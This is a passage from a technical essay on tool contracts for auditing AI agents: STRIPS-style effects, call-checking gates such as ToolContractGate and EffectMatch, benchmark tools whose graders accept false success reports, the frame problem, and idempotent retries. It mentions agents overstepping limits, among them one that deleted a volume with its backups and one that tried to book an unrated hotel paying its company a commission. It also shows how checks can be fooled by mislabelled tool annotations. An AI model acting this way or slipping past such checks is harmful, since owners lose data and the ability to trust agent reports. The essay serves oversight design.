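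STRIPS, a planning program that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, treats the state of the world as a set of facts. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. If s is the set of facts before the action, the set afterwards is

s′ = (s \ Deletes) ∪ Adds

Facts on neither list stay as they were. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), from 1998, gave researchers a common notation for such actions. A short PDDL description of the backup tool might be:

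```
(:action delete_backup
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (present ?b) (approved ?b))
  :effect (not (present ?b)))
```

A planner uses descriptions of what each action changes to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. An engineer can use the same descriptions to work out the state that the tool calls in a trace produced.

In the PDDL version, the action always works when its preconditions are true. A real service can reject a call, or return "ok" without doing anything, so a full contract needs more clauses. The table gives such a contract for a backup b, with a test for each clause.

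| Part | Clause | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precondition | The service lists b | Use an unknown identifier and expect "not found" |
| Precondition | The caller's account may delete backups | Call from an account without that right and expect a refusal |
| Precondition | The owner has approved the removal of b | Call without an approval and expect the harness to block it |
| Effect | b is gone from the list and from the disk | Inspect both after a successful call |
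| Success signal | The service returns "ok" if and only if it has removed b | Delete b twice and expect an error the second time |
| Refusal | If a precondition is false, nothing changes | Compare the server before and after each refused call |
| Frame condition | Other backups and all settings stay the same | Compare them before and after a successful call |
| Timing | The removal is complete when the reply arrives | Inspect the disk immediately after the reply |

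The harness has to enforce the approval clause, because the backup service has no record of approvals.

### From a trace to a predicted state

If each tool has a contract, an engineer can start from a known state and apply the changes the contracts specify for each successful call, in order.

| Recorded call and result | Change according to the contract | Predicted state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | None | `mon` and `tue` present, retention 30 days |
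| `delete_backup(mon)`, ok | `mon` removed | `tue` present, retention 30 days |
| `set_retention(days=1)`, updated | Retention becomes 1 day | `tue` present, retention 1 day |

The predicted state contains Tuesday's backup, but the expiry job will remove that backup overnight if it is more than a day old. The engineer applied the contracts correctly, but the contract for `set_retention` was incomplete because it left out the backups that the expiry job removes under the new setting.

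An error like this carries over into later predictions, because each one starts from the last predicted state. A `list_backups` call the next day would show that the backup was missing, but the engineer couldn't tell from the list whether the contract was wrong or the colleague's script had removed the file.

### Checking results against stored facts

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maintains a predicted state while the agent works. The system stores trusted facts as named values. Before each call, it checks the tool's precondition against these facts. After the call, it checks the tool's postcondition against the facts and the returned result. If the result passes, the system updates the facts. Otherwise it discards the result, leaves the facts unchanged and tries another tool.

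In one example, a weather tool returns a temperature and the word "sunny" but no humidity. The postcondition requires all three, so ToolGate rejects the result and queries a second weather service.

This works for lookups but can go wrong when a tool changes something. ToolGate checks the postcondition against the reply, not the server's state, so a well-formed "ok" from `delete_backup` could pass even if the backup were still there. If the service deleted the backup but sent a malformed reply, ToolGate would still treat the backup as present and might try to delete it again with a different tool.

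On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tool servers, the checks rejected 29.4% of tool calls. Of all calls, 17.6% failed a precondition, often because the model had invented a value such as a file identifier, and 11.8% failed a postcondition. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on three groups of tasks was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% with neither. The success rates measure completed tasks, so they don't show how often the stored facts matched the state of the servers.

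### Learned and declared contracts

Writing contracts by hand takes time, and they go out of date when the tools change. *Contract2Tool* uses language models to infer the contracts, and tests this method on 100 synthetic tools whose correct contracts are known. The table gives F1 scores, which are 1 for a perfect answer and lower when a model misses correct items or adds wrong ones. The first four rows are averages over several models. The last row shows the best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 with documentation and recorded runs.

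| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Whole contract correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The same plus input and output formats | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The same plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and recorded runs, best model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The models could get the preconditions from the documentation, but it didn't help them with effects. For a calendar search, several models inferred that the tool produces a list of events. The correct contract listed an event identifier, which the next tool needed and which was visible in the recorded runs.

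Some errors in the learned contracts did little harm. Agents completed 98% of tasks when the learned contracts determined which tool they could use at each step, compared with 99% with the correct contracts. The contracts' omissions would matter more to an auditor. They list only what a call produces, whereas STRIPS also lists the facts an action deletes. They also miss any effect that never occurred in the recorded runs. If every recorded `delete_volume` call had removed an empty volume, the learned contract wouldn't mention backups.

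Tool developers can also declare effects themselves. The Model Context Protocol lets them mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes these annotations as hints rather than guarantees and warns against trusting them merely because a server supplies them. A developer could dishonestly label a deletion tool as read-only or misclassify `set_retention` by mistake.

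Gupta's program, ToolContractGate, compares each request with a contract that the operator has approved. Its ten checks include the tool's name and version, the caller's permissions, the format of the arguments and the declared level of side effects. At startup, it also verifies that the approved description of the interface hasn't changed. In a synthetic benchmark, it detected all 35 unsafe requests, blocking 29, holding three for review and warning about three. It blocked none of the 10 safe requests. Checking only the format of the arguments detected eight of the 35.

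Every unsafe request in that benchmark visibly contradicted its contract or the operator's policy. ToolContractGate doesn't examine what a tool does when it runs, so a service could start deleting more than before and still pass every check if its description stayed the same. A request that omits its side-effect level also passes the side-effect check.

### Testing tools against their documentation

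An approved contract can still describe its tool incorrectly. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) looked for such mismatches in the simulated tools of four agent benchmarks. They reported their findings to three of the benchmark teams in September 2026.

For most tools, a person or a language model wrote a contract from the text that advertises the tool, such as its documentation. The contract cited the exact line for each clause that came from that text. A checking program then built a fresh environment, recorded its state, called the tool and recorded the state again. For each precondition, it made one call that satisfied the precondition and one that violated it. For each argument that should matter, it made several calls that differed only in that argument. The researchers checked one benchmark, MedAgentBench, by reading its code.

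Simulated tools are deliberately simpler than real ones, so the researchers needed a way to separate simplifications from defects. They counted a simplification as harmless only if the agent could read about it, which excluded comments in the source code. Their six classes of defect are:

| Class | What happens | Example found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change is absent | A medical records tool that stores nothing |
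| Unenforced precondition | The tool returns no error, or changes something, although a precondition is false | A data purchase for a suspended phone line |
| Ignored argument | Varying an argument that should matter makes no difference to the state | A car rental that loses the end time but repeats it in the success message |
| Partial effect | Some advertised changes happen and others don't | A flight cancellation that never releases the seats |
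| Invariant break | A permitted series of calls breaks a condition that should always hold | None |
| Reset leak | A reset doesn't restore the initial state | None |

Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven defects among 34 state-changing tools. They included some tools they already knew to be defective, so these figures don't give a defect rate. They then covered all 25 state-changing tools in AgentDojo and found that at least five differ from their documentation.

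The phone line example comes from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Its `refuel_data` tool sells extra data and is documented as requiring an active line, but the code that checks this is commented out. When the checking program requested 40 GB for a suspended line, the tool added the data, created an $80 bill and reported success. An auditor who assumed that the tool enforced this requirement would wrongly infer from the successful purchase that the line was active.

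The benchmark's scoring program didn't catch the error either. Bellibatlu and colleagues changed 1,120 reference solutions to suspend the line before the purchase and resume it afterward. The scorer gave all 1,120 full marks, then failed them all once the researchers had repaired the tool. The researchers designed these sequences to trigger the defect, and no unmodified reference solution does so, so the result doesn't show how many published scores are wrong.

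MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent asks to change a record, the benchmark returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The developers disclosed this in their paper, but not in anything the agent reads. The grader accepts the success message as evidence and doesn't check the record for the change. Published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. They measure whether agents sent the right request, which may be useful to know, but they don't show that any patient record changed.

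A defective tool can also pass these tests. To measure what their checker misses, the researchers inserted 51 faults into the real tools. The checker detected 11 and missed 33, and the other seven attempts ended in errors or gave no verdict. In 29 of the 33 misses, a clause in the contract covered the fault, but no test call made the faulty tool behave differently from the original. Some of those faults may have had no effect at all.

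False alarms were less common. All 25 alarms on deliberately inserted faults, including some in a small test environment, were correct. But the checker flagged two of five harmless cases designed to resemble defects. In one, it called a tool with the same baggage counts the reservation already had, then treated the lack of change as a sign that the tool had ignored the argument.

Reading the source code revealed most of the defects, and the checker then confirmed them. The checker found one new defect when the researchers ran it on 12 more AgentDojo tools. A calendar tool marked events as cancelled, but they still appeared in the calendar.

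The missed faults suggest that an engineer testing `delete_backup` should vary the server's state as well as the arguments. A test with only one backup wouldn't reveal a fault that occurs only when two backups share data.

### Comparing approved and observed changes

No set of tests covers every state a server will be in. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which instead checks the changes each time an agent runs an operation.

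Before the operation, the application responsible for the task supplies a multiset A of the changes it accepts. A multiset is a collection in which repeats count, so two identical refunds are different from one. EffectMatch then collects the changes that the operation makes in a second multiset, E, and gives one of three verdicts:

- exact, if E is complete and equal to A;
- diverged, if E is complete and differs from A;
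- indeterminate, if EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete.

Suppose an application approves one change to an invoice:

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

The database also has a trigger, which is code that runs automatically when a table changes. When the agent's command updates the invoice, the trigger adds a notification that nobody approved:

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, notification for 4711 inserted}

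The command returns success, and anyone who reads only the invoice will see it marked as paid. But E contains a change that A lacks, so the verdict is "diverged". Because EffectMatch has kept the database transaction open, it can cancel both changes and leave the invoice pending. It also saves the decision so that later steps don't proceed as if the invoice had been paid.

The verdict depends on how much detail the multisets contain. If they record only operations, tables and the number of writes, two imports of 200 customers look the same even if one contains a wrong name. If they record only net changes, they miss changes that are later undone, just as snapshots do.

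Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. They used each task's request and initial data to work out the approved changes, then modified some runs by omitting, duplicating or altering writes, or by changing extra fields. EffectMatch accepted all 36 unmodified runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. A system that rolled back only after a tool error accepted all 117 of the wrong runs. EffectMatch also accepted 27 runs in which a duplicated call had made no difference to the result. A rule against repeated calls would have rejected those 27 runs.

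In three database tasks, the researchers used hidden triggers to produce 27 wrong results. A rule that examined the submitted commands accepted all 27 results because the commands were unchanged, but EffectMatch rejected them all.

A larger test on 206 tasks also had no wrong results among the runs that EffectMatch accepted. But the approved changes in that test came from saved runs of the same tools, so a defect in a tool could appear in both A and E and go unnoticed. In a separate test with live agents, all 108 episodes, half of which used EffectMatch, reached the correct result. EffectMatch at first failed to save three of these results, so the researchers fixed the problem and reran the episodes. The agents made no errors in the final results, so this test didn't show whether EffectMatch would catch an agent's mistakes.

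These verdicts all depend on E being complete. Before running a command, the PostgreSQL version of EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the command's account could make a lasting change. If it can't classify a route, it does not start. Engineers must register the relevant tables, triggers and functions in advance, and EffectMatch locks the registered tables during the operation. The company must also restrict network access and keep the database's functions and administrator permissions stable. A tool like `run_shell` would probably not qualify, because a script could make changes outside the registered tables.

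When an outside service can't hold a change back, EffectMatch can read the result afterwards and stop later steps, but it can't undo the change. In a test with GitHub, it read back only five fields of an issue, including the title and labels, so it would have missed a change anywhere else.

### Trusting the author of a contract

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a design in which nobody has to trust the agent. The agent must attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

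In the travel example, the contract limits spending to €2,000 and requires each booked hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agent's company a commission but has no rating yet. The booking doesn't happen because the agent can't prove that it respects the contract, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the agent's motive.

The proofs rely on models of the tools, which people have to supply. If the model of `set_retention` left out the expiry job, for example, the Airlock would accept a proof that shortening the retention period removes no backup. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that the parties must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools, and that enforcement can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

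The owner therefore trusts the people who wrote the contract and tool descriptions, rather than the agent. This is often an improvement because an engineer can check a contract in advance, just as they can check permissions. But a mistake in a contract can affect every episode that relies on it.

A contract's source also determines which mistakes it can reveal. A contract derived from the code of `refuel_data` would omit the disabled check, so the tool would appear to conform. The audit exposed the defect because its contract came from the documentation. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues take the approved changes from the application and evidence of the actual changes from the database, because an agent that supplied either could vouch for its own work.

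Having two authors separately write a contract for the same tool can reveal ambiguous wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared contracts that separate language-model sessions had written for the same tools. For four tools, the contracts gave the same verdict in 98 of 99 comparisons. The sessions used the same family of models, so they may have shared some misreadings. Human authors working separately could also make the same mistake if the documentation is incomplete. If the manual for `set_retention` doesn't mention the expiry job, even careful readers will probably all leave it out of their contracts.

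## Specifying what each tool call leaves unchanged

The contract for `delete_backup` included a frame condition that other backups and all settings stay the same. This condition covers Tuesday's backup, the retention period, the disk volumes and everything else on the server. An engineer can conclude from a trace that Tuesday's backup still exists only if every call in the trace has a similar condition, because a list of what a call changes doesn't rule out other changes.

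### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. They were trying to prove in formal logic that someone could start a conversation by looking up a number in a phone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their axioms didn't imply that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number. They could add an axiom for that, but with n actions and m facts that can change, they might need up to mn such axioms.

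Suppose an agent has 25 tools and its server's state has 40 fields, such as the retention period or whether a given backup exists. Someone then has to decide whether each tool can change each field, which means checking up to 1,000 pairs. Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate in their lecture slides *Actions* that this takes about two axioms per pair, because a yes-or-no fact needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. Most of the axioms would cover a tool and an unrelated field, such as `list_backups` and the retention period.

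STRIPS avoids writing these axioms by assuming that any fact an action doesn't list stays the same. But Thielscher points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999) that STRIPS-style planning requires complete information about the state, which an auditor of a busy server rarely has. In 1980, Ray Reiter proposed a more general default rule, under which facts persist unless there is reason to conclude otherwise. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, researchers distrusted this rule for years, until advances in logic programming and in programs that solve logical formulas vindicated it.

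### One axiom for each field

In 1991 Reiter published another solution, which works in ordinary logic and needs one axiom per field, called a successor-state axiom. Under this axiom, a fact is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

To write one for "backup b exists", the engineer treats the backup service's nightly jobs as actions too. Here `create_backup` makes a new backup and `expire_old` removes those older than the retention period:

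```
b exists after action a  if and only if
    a is create_backup(b), or
    b existed before a, and
        a is not delete_backup(b), and
        a is not delete_volume(v), where v holds b, and
        a is not expire_old with b past the retention period
```

The axiom doesn't mention `set_retention`, because changing the setting doesn't itself remove a backup. The setting affects the axiom's last line, so the loss happens when `expire_old` runs. The engineer can use the axiom to predict the loss of Tuesday's backup, which the incomplete contract for `set_retention` left out, but only after adding the overnight job to the sequence of actions.

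For the whole server, 40 such axioms replace writing out 1,000 separate decisions. Reiter's method also needs one precondition axiom per tool, which adds 25. A successor-state axiom gets longer as more actions affect its field, but most fields have only a few such actions. If an average of three tools can change each field, the axioms list 120 tool-field pairs and imply that the other 880 involve no change.

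An engineer can also use the axiom to reason backwards. If Monday's backup existed before an action and was missing afterwards, the action must have been one of those the axiom lists. In the argument for the owner's claim, this step led to the conclusion that only `delete_backup(mon)` could have removed Monday's backup.

The conclusion depends on what Brachman and Levesque call the completeness assumption, that the engineer has listed every condition under which an action changes the fact. They also assume that outsiders take no hidden actions, so the axiom gives a wrong answer whenever the colleague's script runs. Someone still has to consider all 1,000 pairs to know that the list is complete, so Reiter's axioms reduce the writing much more than the checking.

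Thielscher separates the effort of specifying what stays the same from the effort of computing it. In his example, a murder mystery, a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea. To prove that the tea killed her, a detective first has to prove that she was still alive after he poured the milk. A successor-state axiom makes this possible without a special axiom about milk, but the detective must still derive "the aunt is alive" again at each step in between. For agent logs, this computation is small. Deriving the values of 40 fields after each of 50 calls takes 2,000 applications of the axioms, which a computer can do almost instantly.

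### Indirect effects and unlisted preconditions

An engineer who built the axiom from tool descriptions alone might have omitted the line about volumes, because the description of `delete_volume` might mention only the volume. Deleting a volume also deletes the backups on it, since a backup can't exist without the volume that holds it. Working out such indirect effects is known as the ramification problem. PocketOS lost its backups this way when its agent deleted a volume.

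Writing down the fact about storage and letting a program work out the rest isn't enough. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) shows why with the example of a power plant. Its rule is that water flows towards the boiler if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on. When an operator switches on the pump, the rule is satisfied if water starts to flow, but also if the power supply has just failed or the pump has just broken. Each outcome involves one further change, so a program that looks for the fewest changes can't choose between them.

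The same ambiguity arises after `delete_volume(vol-7)`. The fact about storage holds if Monday's backup is gone, but also if the backup has somehow moved to another volume. McIlraith resolves this by reading such rules only from cause to effect. The engineer would write "when a volume disappears, the backups on it disappear", and McIlraith's procedure would combine this rule with the direct effects to produce the line about volumes in the axiom.

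The procedure works only if the rules contain no circular dependencies. For example, two folders may be synchronised so that a file missing from either one is removed from the other. Each folder's contents then depend on the other's, and the engineer needs another method.

The qualification problem concerns the reverse omission, an unlisted condition that stops an action from working. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of further requirements. `delete_backup` might likewise fail because the disk is read-only, a lawyer has ordered the company to keep the file, or another program has locked it.

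The same rule can cause either problem, depending on how the system's designers enforce it. When a database links orders to customers, the designer can make it either refuse to delete a customer who still has orders or delete the orders too. A provider that refuses to delete a volume holding backups has chosen the first option. The rule that every backup needs a volume is compatible with both options, so the engineer has to find out which one the designers chose.

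For the owner's claim, overlooking an indirect effect is more dangerous than overlooking a precondition, because it leads the engineer to predict that a backup exists when it is gone. Overlooking a precondition leads the engineer to predict that a backup is gone when it still exists, and the service's error message will often reveal this mistake. For the claim that a refund was issued, overlooking a precondition matters more, because the engineer might count a refund that never happened.

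### Frame conditions in software specifications

Software developers face the same problem when they specify procedures. In 1995 Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Reiter pointed out that specifications become long and hard to change when every procedure has to list what it leaves alone. If a developer adds a 41st field to the server, all 25 tool contracts may need a new line. The three researchers adapted the method of reasoning backwards from a change to its possible causes. With their version, the developer can write one statement for the new field, listing the procedures that may change it.

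A more common solution is a "modifies" clause, which lists what a procedure may change and forbids changes to anything else that already exists. In a notation close to that of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the contract might be:

```
delete_backup(b)
    requires  b exists
    modifies  backups[b]
    ensures   b does not exist
```

The clause permits a change without requiring one, so the contract also needs the `ensures` line. A verifier can check the program's code against the clause and reject code that might change `backups[tue]` during a call for `mon`. When the verifier checks a program that calls `delete_backup`, it treats everything the clause lists as unknown after the call, except where the `ensures` line gives a value.

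A fixed list doesn't work for `delete_volume`, because the files on a volume change from day to day. Ioannis Kassios introduced dynamic frames for such cases in 2006. A dynamic frame is a set of storage locations, named in the specification, that can grow or shrink as the program runs. The contract for `delete_volume(v)` could allow changes to v and `contents(v)`, which is whatever is on the volume at the time of the call. Under this contract, deleting `vol-7` must leave Tuesday's backup intact if it is on another volume, but may remove it if the agent moved it to `vol-7` an hour earlier. An auditor therefore needs to know what was on the volume at the time of the call, which the agent's trace may not record.

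Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, lets a developer prove something about a small part of the state and then extend the proof to a larger one. It adds the symbol ∗ to Hoare's notation. P ∗ R means that the state can be divided into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. The frame rule is:

from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

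The program C must also not assign a new value to any variable that appears in R. For example, let P be "Monday's backup is present", Q "Monday's backup is absent" and R "Tuesday's backup is present". A proof that `delete_backup(mon)` removes Monday's backup then also proves that it leaves Tuesday's in place.

This works because a triple in separation logic is a stronger claim than Hoare's original. C's footprint, the existing part of the state that it uses, must lie within what P describes. A program that deleted both backups wouldn't satisfy the triple, because P doesn't describe Tuesday's backup.

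The requirement that the two parts don't overlap can fail on a real backup server. To save space, Tuesday's backup may store only what has changed since Monday's. Restoring Tuesday's data then requires Monday's file, so the state can't be divided into one part for each backup, and the frame rule doesn't apply. Nor should it, because deleting Monday's backup would make Tuesday's useless even though Tuesday's file would still be on the disk.

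### Narrow and general tools

The length of a modifies list depends mostly on how general the tool is. The table gives rough lists for five tools, assuming the engineer has placed no special restrictions on them.

| Tool | What it may change |
| --- | --- |
| `list_backups()` | Nothing, apart from an access log |
| `set_ticket_status(t, status)` | The status and last-edited time of ticket t, and anything the database's triggers write |
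| `delete_volume(v)` | The volume v, everything on it at the time of the call, and any backup that depends on those files |
| `run_shell(command)` | Everything its account can write or delete, and everything that depends on those files or settings |
| A web browser | Everything that the accounts logged in to it can change |

The simplest frame condition is that a read-only action leaves the state unchanged. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) models an action as a function that takes the environment's state e and returns a new state e′ and an observation. For read-only actions, e′ = e. Write actions may change e in any way. If 10 of the 25 tools really are read-only, this condition settles 400 of the 1,000 pairs but none of the other 600.

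Labels on published tools have a similar limitation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites Trofimov and Novikov's 2026 census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that the standard labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", were common but too coarse to show what a call does.

The tools in *Small agents should know what their tools do* have more detailed declarations, which work much like modifies lists. `update_event` reads and writes only `event:{event_id}`, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, which covers every event. If the program that analyses a trace doesn't yet have the value of an argument, it substitutes a wildcard and so treats the call as having the larger footprint. Two calls can affect each other only if one writes something that the other reads or writes. The idea comes from type-and-effect systems, which Lucassen and Gifford introduced in 1988 so that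 compilers could determine which parts of a program might interfere.

The paper uses these footprints to find unnecessary calls. If a call appears redundant, a program replays the run without it and checks that the final state is the same and no new errors appear. This tests the prediction on one run at a time and doesn't prove that a tool always stays within its footprint.

Other recent work tests for unwanted changes directly. The AppWorld benchmark, for example, checks its simulated apps for them after a task. Bellibatlu and colleagues include explicit frame clauses in their contracts. They had to supply both clauses for `refuel_data` themselves because the tool's public description and code comments gave no basis for either, and their audit leaves such clauses out of its headline results. An engineer who relies on a tool's documentation may have the same problem, because documentation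 usually explains what a tool is for.

A shell's possible effects can't be given in a short list, because they depend on the command. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examines the tools of one agent whose harness hid 100 of them until the agent searched for them. The paper sorts effects into ten classes. The tools visible at the start covered every class that the hidden ones did, partly because one of them was a shell, which could produce effects in five classes by itself. The agent could still produce effects in those five classes if every specialised tool were removed. The agent did the sorting from the tools' descriptions, and the paper calls the result "a reading, not an audit".

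A shell also causes a logical problem in the axiom for "backup b exists". Brachman and Levesque note that Reiter's solution assumes each action has a determined effect, but the trace doesn't determine the effect of `run_shell("tidy.sh")`. The cautious approach is to treat every field the shell can reach as unknown after each shell call, until something reads it again. With an administrator's shell, that could be all 40 fields.

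An engineer can sometimes get a shorter list by analysing a script before it runs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. At each point in a script, the analysis records which kinds of effect are possible and what they could act on. It describes file paths and network addresses with patterns, and numbers with ranges. If it can't describe a value in one of these ways, it assumes that anything is possible. If `tidy.sh` contains only `rm /logs/*.tmp`, the result is "may delete temporary files in `/logs`", so the script can't affect the backups. If the script runs whatever text it receives, the result is "may do anything". The paper's strictest level of verification excludes skills that run arbitrary code, which rules out most of what makes a shell useful to an agent.

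### Restricting a tool instead of specifying it

An engineer who can't work out what a tool leaves unchanged can restrict what it is able to change. If `run_shell` runs under an account that can't change `/backups`, as in the list of routes, the permissions make the frame condition true for direct changes to backup files, so the engineer doesn't need to model the commands. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections, works the same way, as does a password that gives access to only one part of a service.

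Suppose that of the 25 tools, 10 are read-only, 14 are narrow enough for written lists, and the last is a shell whose account can change 12 of the 40 fields. The 1,000 pairs then divide as follows:

| Tools | Pairs | What settles them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 read-only tools | 400 | Their read-only contracts |
| 14 narrow tools | 560 | Their modifies lists |
| Shell, fields outside its permissions | 28 | The restriction |
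| Shell, fields inside its permissions | 12 | Nothing |

The last 12 pairs may include the fields that matter most. A coding agent needs write access to the project it is working on, so the sandbox won't stop it from deleting a day of unsaved work there. Similarly, an account limited to customer tickets can still close all of them.

Permissions may also be too coarse to support the owner's claim. An agent that removes approved backups needs permission to delete backups, and on many systems that permission applies to a whole folder. Restricting permissions alone can't guarantee that a call to delete Monday's backup leaves Tuesday's in place. The company needs either a narrow tool with a tested contract or a temporary credential for one backup at a time. The broker for cloud services issues such credentials where the service allows it.

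Indirect effects can cross the boundary too. Suppose the shell can write only to `/work`, but `/work` and `/backups` are on the same disk, and the backup service deletes its oldest backup whenever space runs low. A command that fills `/work` with large files will cause the service to delete a backup, even though every permission worked as intended. In separation logic terms, the two areas overlap because they share the disk's free space. Limiting how much the agent's account can store would remove that overlap. To find other overlaps, the engineer has to check what each protected program reads or depends on, as in the list of routes.

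A frame condition also restricts only changes. An agent that can read `/backups` but not write to it could copy customer records to an outside server without changing any backup. If the owner also wants the data kept private, the engineer must restrict what the agent can read and where it can send data.

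## Handling calls whose outcome is unknown

An engineer can use a contract to predict the state of the server after a call that returns "ok" or an error such as "permission denied". If the call times out, the engineer doesn't know whether the server made the changes the contract describes. This matters little for a deletion, because repeating it usually does no further harm. But if an agent repeats a charge to a customer's card after the first one went through, the customer pays twice.

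### Why a timeout leaves the outcome open

A program that sends a request waits only a limited time for the reply. If it asks a payment service to charge a card and the network loses the request, the service never charges the card. If the network loses the reply instead, the service has already charged it. In both cases, the program receives no reply before the deadline, so it cannot tell whether the customer has paid.

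Antithesis's *A distributed systems reliability glossary* classes a timeout as an indefinite error, meaning the operation may have happened, may not have happened, or may still happen minutes later. After a definite error, such as an aborted database transaction, the operation did not happen. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to treat a status 500 response, a general server error, as indeterminate too.

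Even database engineers can misread such errors. In a test Cockroach Labs described, a stored value changed from 1 to 4 within a second, although every attempt to write 4 had been recorded as a failure. One of those writes must have succeeded, and the engineers first suspected that an ambiguous failure had been mislabelled.

There are six cases to distinguish:

| What happened | What the caller typically receives | Effect of sending the request again |
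| --- | --- | --- |
| Not executed | Timeout or server error | Completes the task |
| Executed, but the reply was lost | Timeout or server error | Duplicates the effect |
| Still in flight, for example in a queue | Timeout | Duplicates the effect once the original runs |
| Partly executed | Timeout or "ok" | Repeats the finished part |
| Executed twice, because the network delivered the request twice | "ok" | Adds a third effect |
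| Reported as successful but not executed | "ok" | May complete the task, but nothing prompts a retry |

A false "ok" can come from any system along the way. *When Tools Lie* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an email provider that accepts a message, which a spam filter at the recipient's domain then discards. In another example, a tool that should create an invoice and email it returns a single success value after creating the invoice but not sending the email.

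### A charge that lands late

Suppose an agent sends a request to charge a customer $50, the request gets stuck in a queue, and the agent sends a second one. The table shows how many charges go through without an idempotency key and with the same key on both requests.

| Second | Event | Charges without a key | Charges with one key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent sends the charge | 0 | 0 |
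| 30 | The call times out | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds none | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | The agent sends the charge again and receives "ok" | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | The original request reaches the payment service | 2 | 1 |

Without an idempotency key, the customer pays twice, even though the agent checked an accurate list of charges before retrying. The trace contains only one successful `charge` call, so a rule that allows at most one per invoice would not detect the double payment.

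An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the service recognise copies of the same request. At second 40, the service creates the charge and stores the key with the result. When the original request arrives at second 90 with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't charge the card again.

Services handle repeated requests differently. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the first response and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a 500 error. Version 2 tries to complete the failed work when a client repeats the request. Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for recognizing repeats. An agent that resumes a stalled task the next morning could therefore charge the customer again, even if it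 reuses the original key. To judge whether a retry was safe, an auditor needs the key and time of each attempt.

### Two propositions about retries

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry can't guarantee exactly one execution when delays have no known limit. Suppose a service doesn't accept idempotency keys and creates a new effect for every request. A request times out, then either never runs or runs δ seconds after the timeout. Let λ be the lag before a new effect appears in the service's listings.

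Now take any recovery policy that acts only on what the agent observes, and that always completes the task within T seconds of the timeout in the world where the original never runs. If δ is greater than T + λ, this policy creates a duplicate in the other world. The proof has four steps:

1. In the world where the original never runs, only a new request can complete the task, so the policy sends one within T seconds.
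2. In the other world, the original hasn't run by that time, so every check has returned the same answer.
3. Since the policy acts only on observations, it sends the new request in that world too.
4. The original then runs as well, which makes two effects.

In the charge example, T is 10 seconds, λ is zero and δ is 60 seconds. An agent that never retried would avoid the duplicate, but the charge would never be made if the network had lost the request. Cancelling the original request isn't reliable either, because it may still take effect after the cancellation.

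Waiting works if the service guarantees that no request runs more than Δ seconds after its timeout. The agent can then wait Δ + λ seconds, check for the effect, and retry only if it is absent. But according to Li, few services document such a limit. A person who can inspect the service's queue could also distinguish the two cases.

An auditor who looks for duplicates has a related problem. Bollig describes a system in which every hidden error eventually becomes visible, but after a delay that can be arbitrarily long. An auditor of such a system could never set a date by which all the errors would have appeared.

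Li's other proposition is that keys are enough to ensure that a request takes effect exactly once. It assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, so the request takes effect at least once. It takes effect no more than once because every copy has the same key, including a late original or one that the network delivered twice.

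The proof covers the first five cases in the table but not a false report of success, because it relies on the acknowledgement being true. The agent may also never receive an acknowledgement. If version 1 of Stripe's API first responds with a 500 error, each repeat of the request returns the same error, and the agent has to look up the charge instead.

### The LIMBO experiments

Li tested these situations in LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Its 12 task templates include billing several customers for an invoice. LIMBO attaches one of 12 kinds of fault to a chosen write, and the agent receives the same timeout message whatever happened to the request. A program then grades each episode from a ledger of committed effects.

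The study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models and four agent harnesses, three of them commercial or open and one minimal. In each task, every action was supposed to happen exactly once. The table shows how often episodes with the minimal harness contained a duplicate action.

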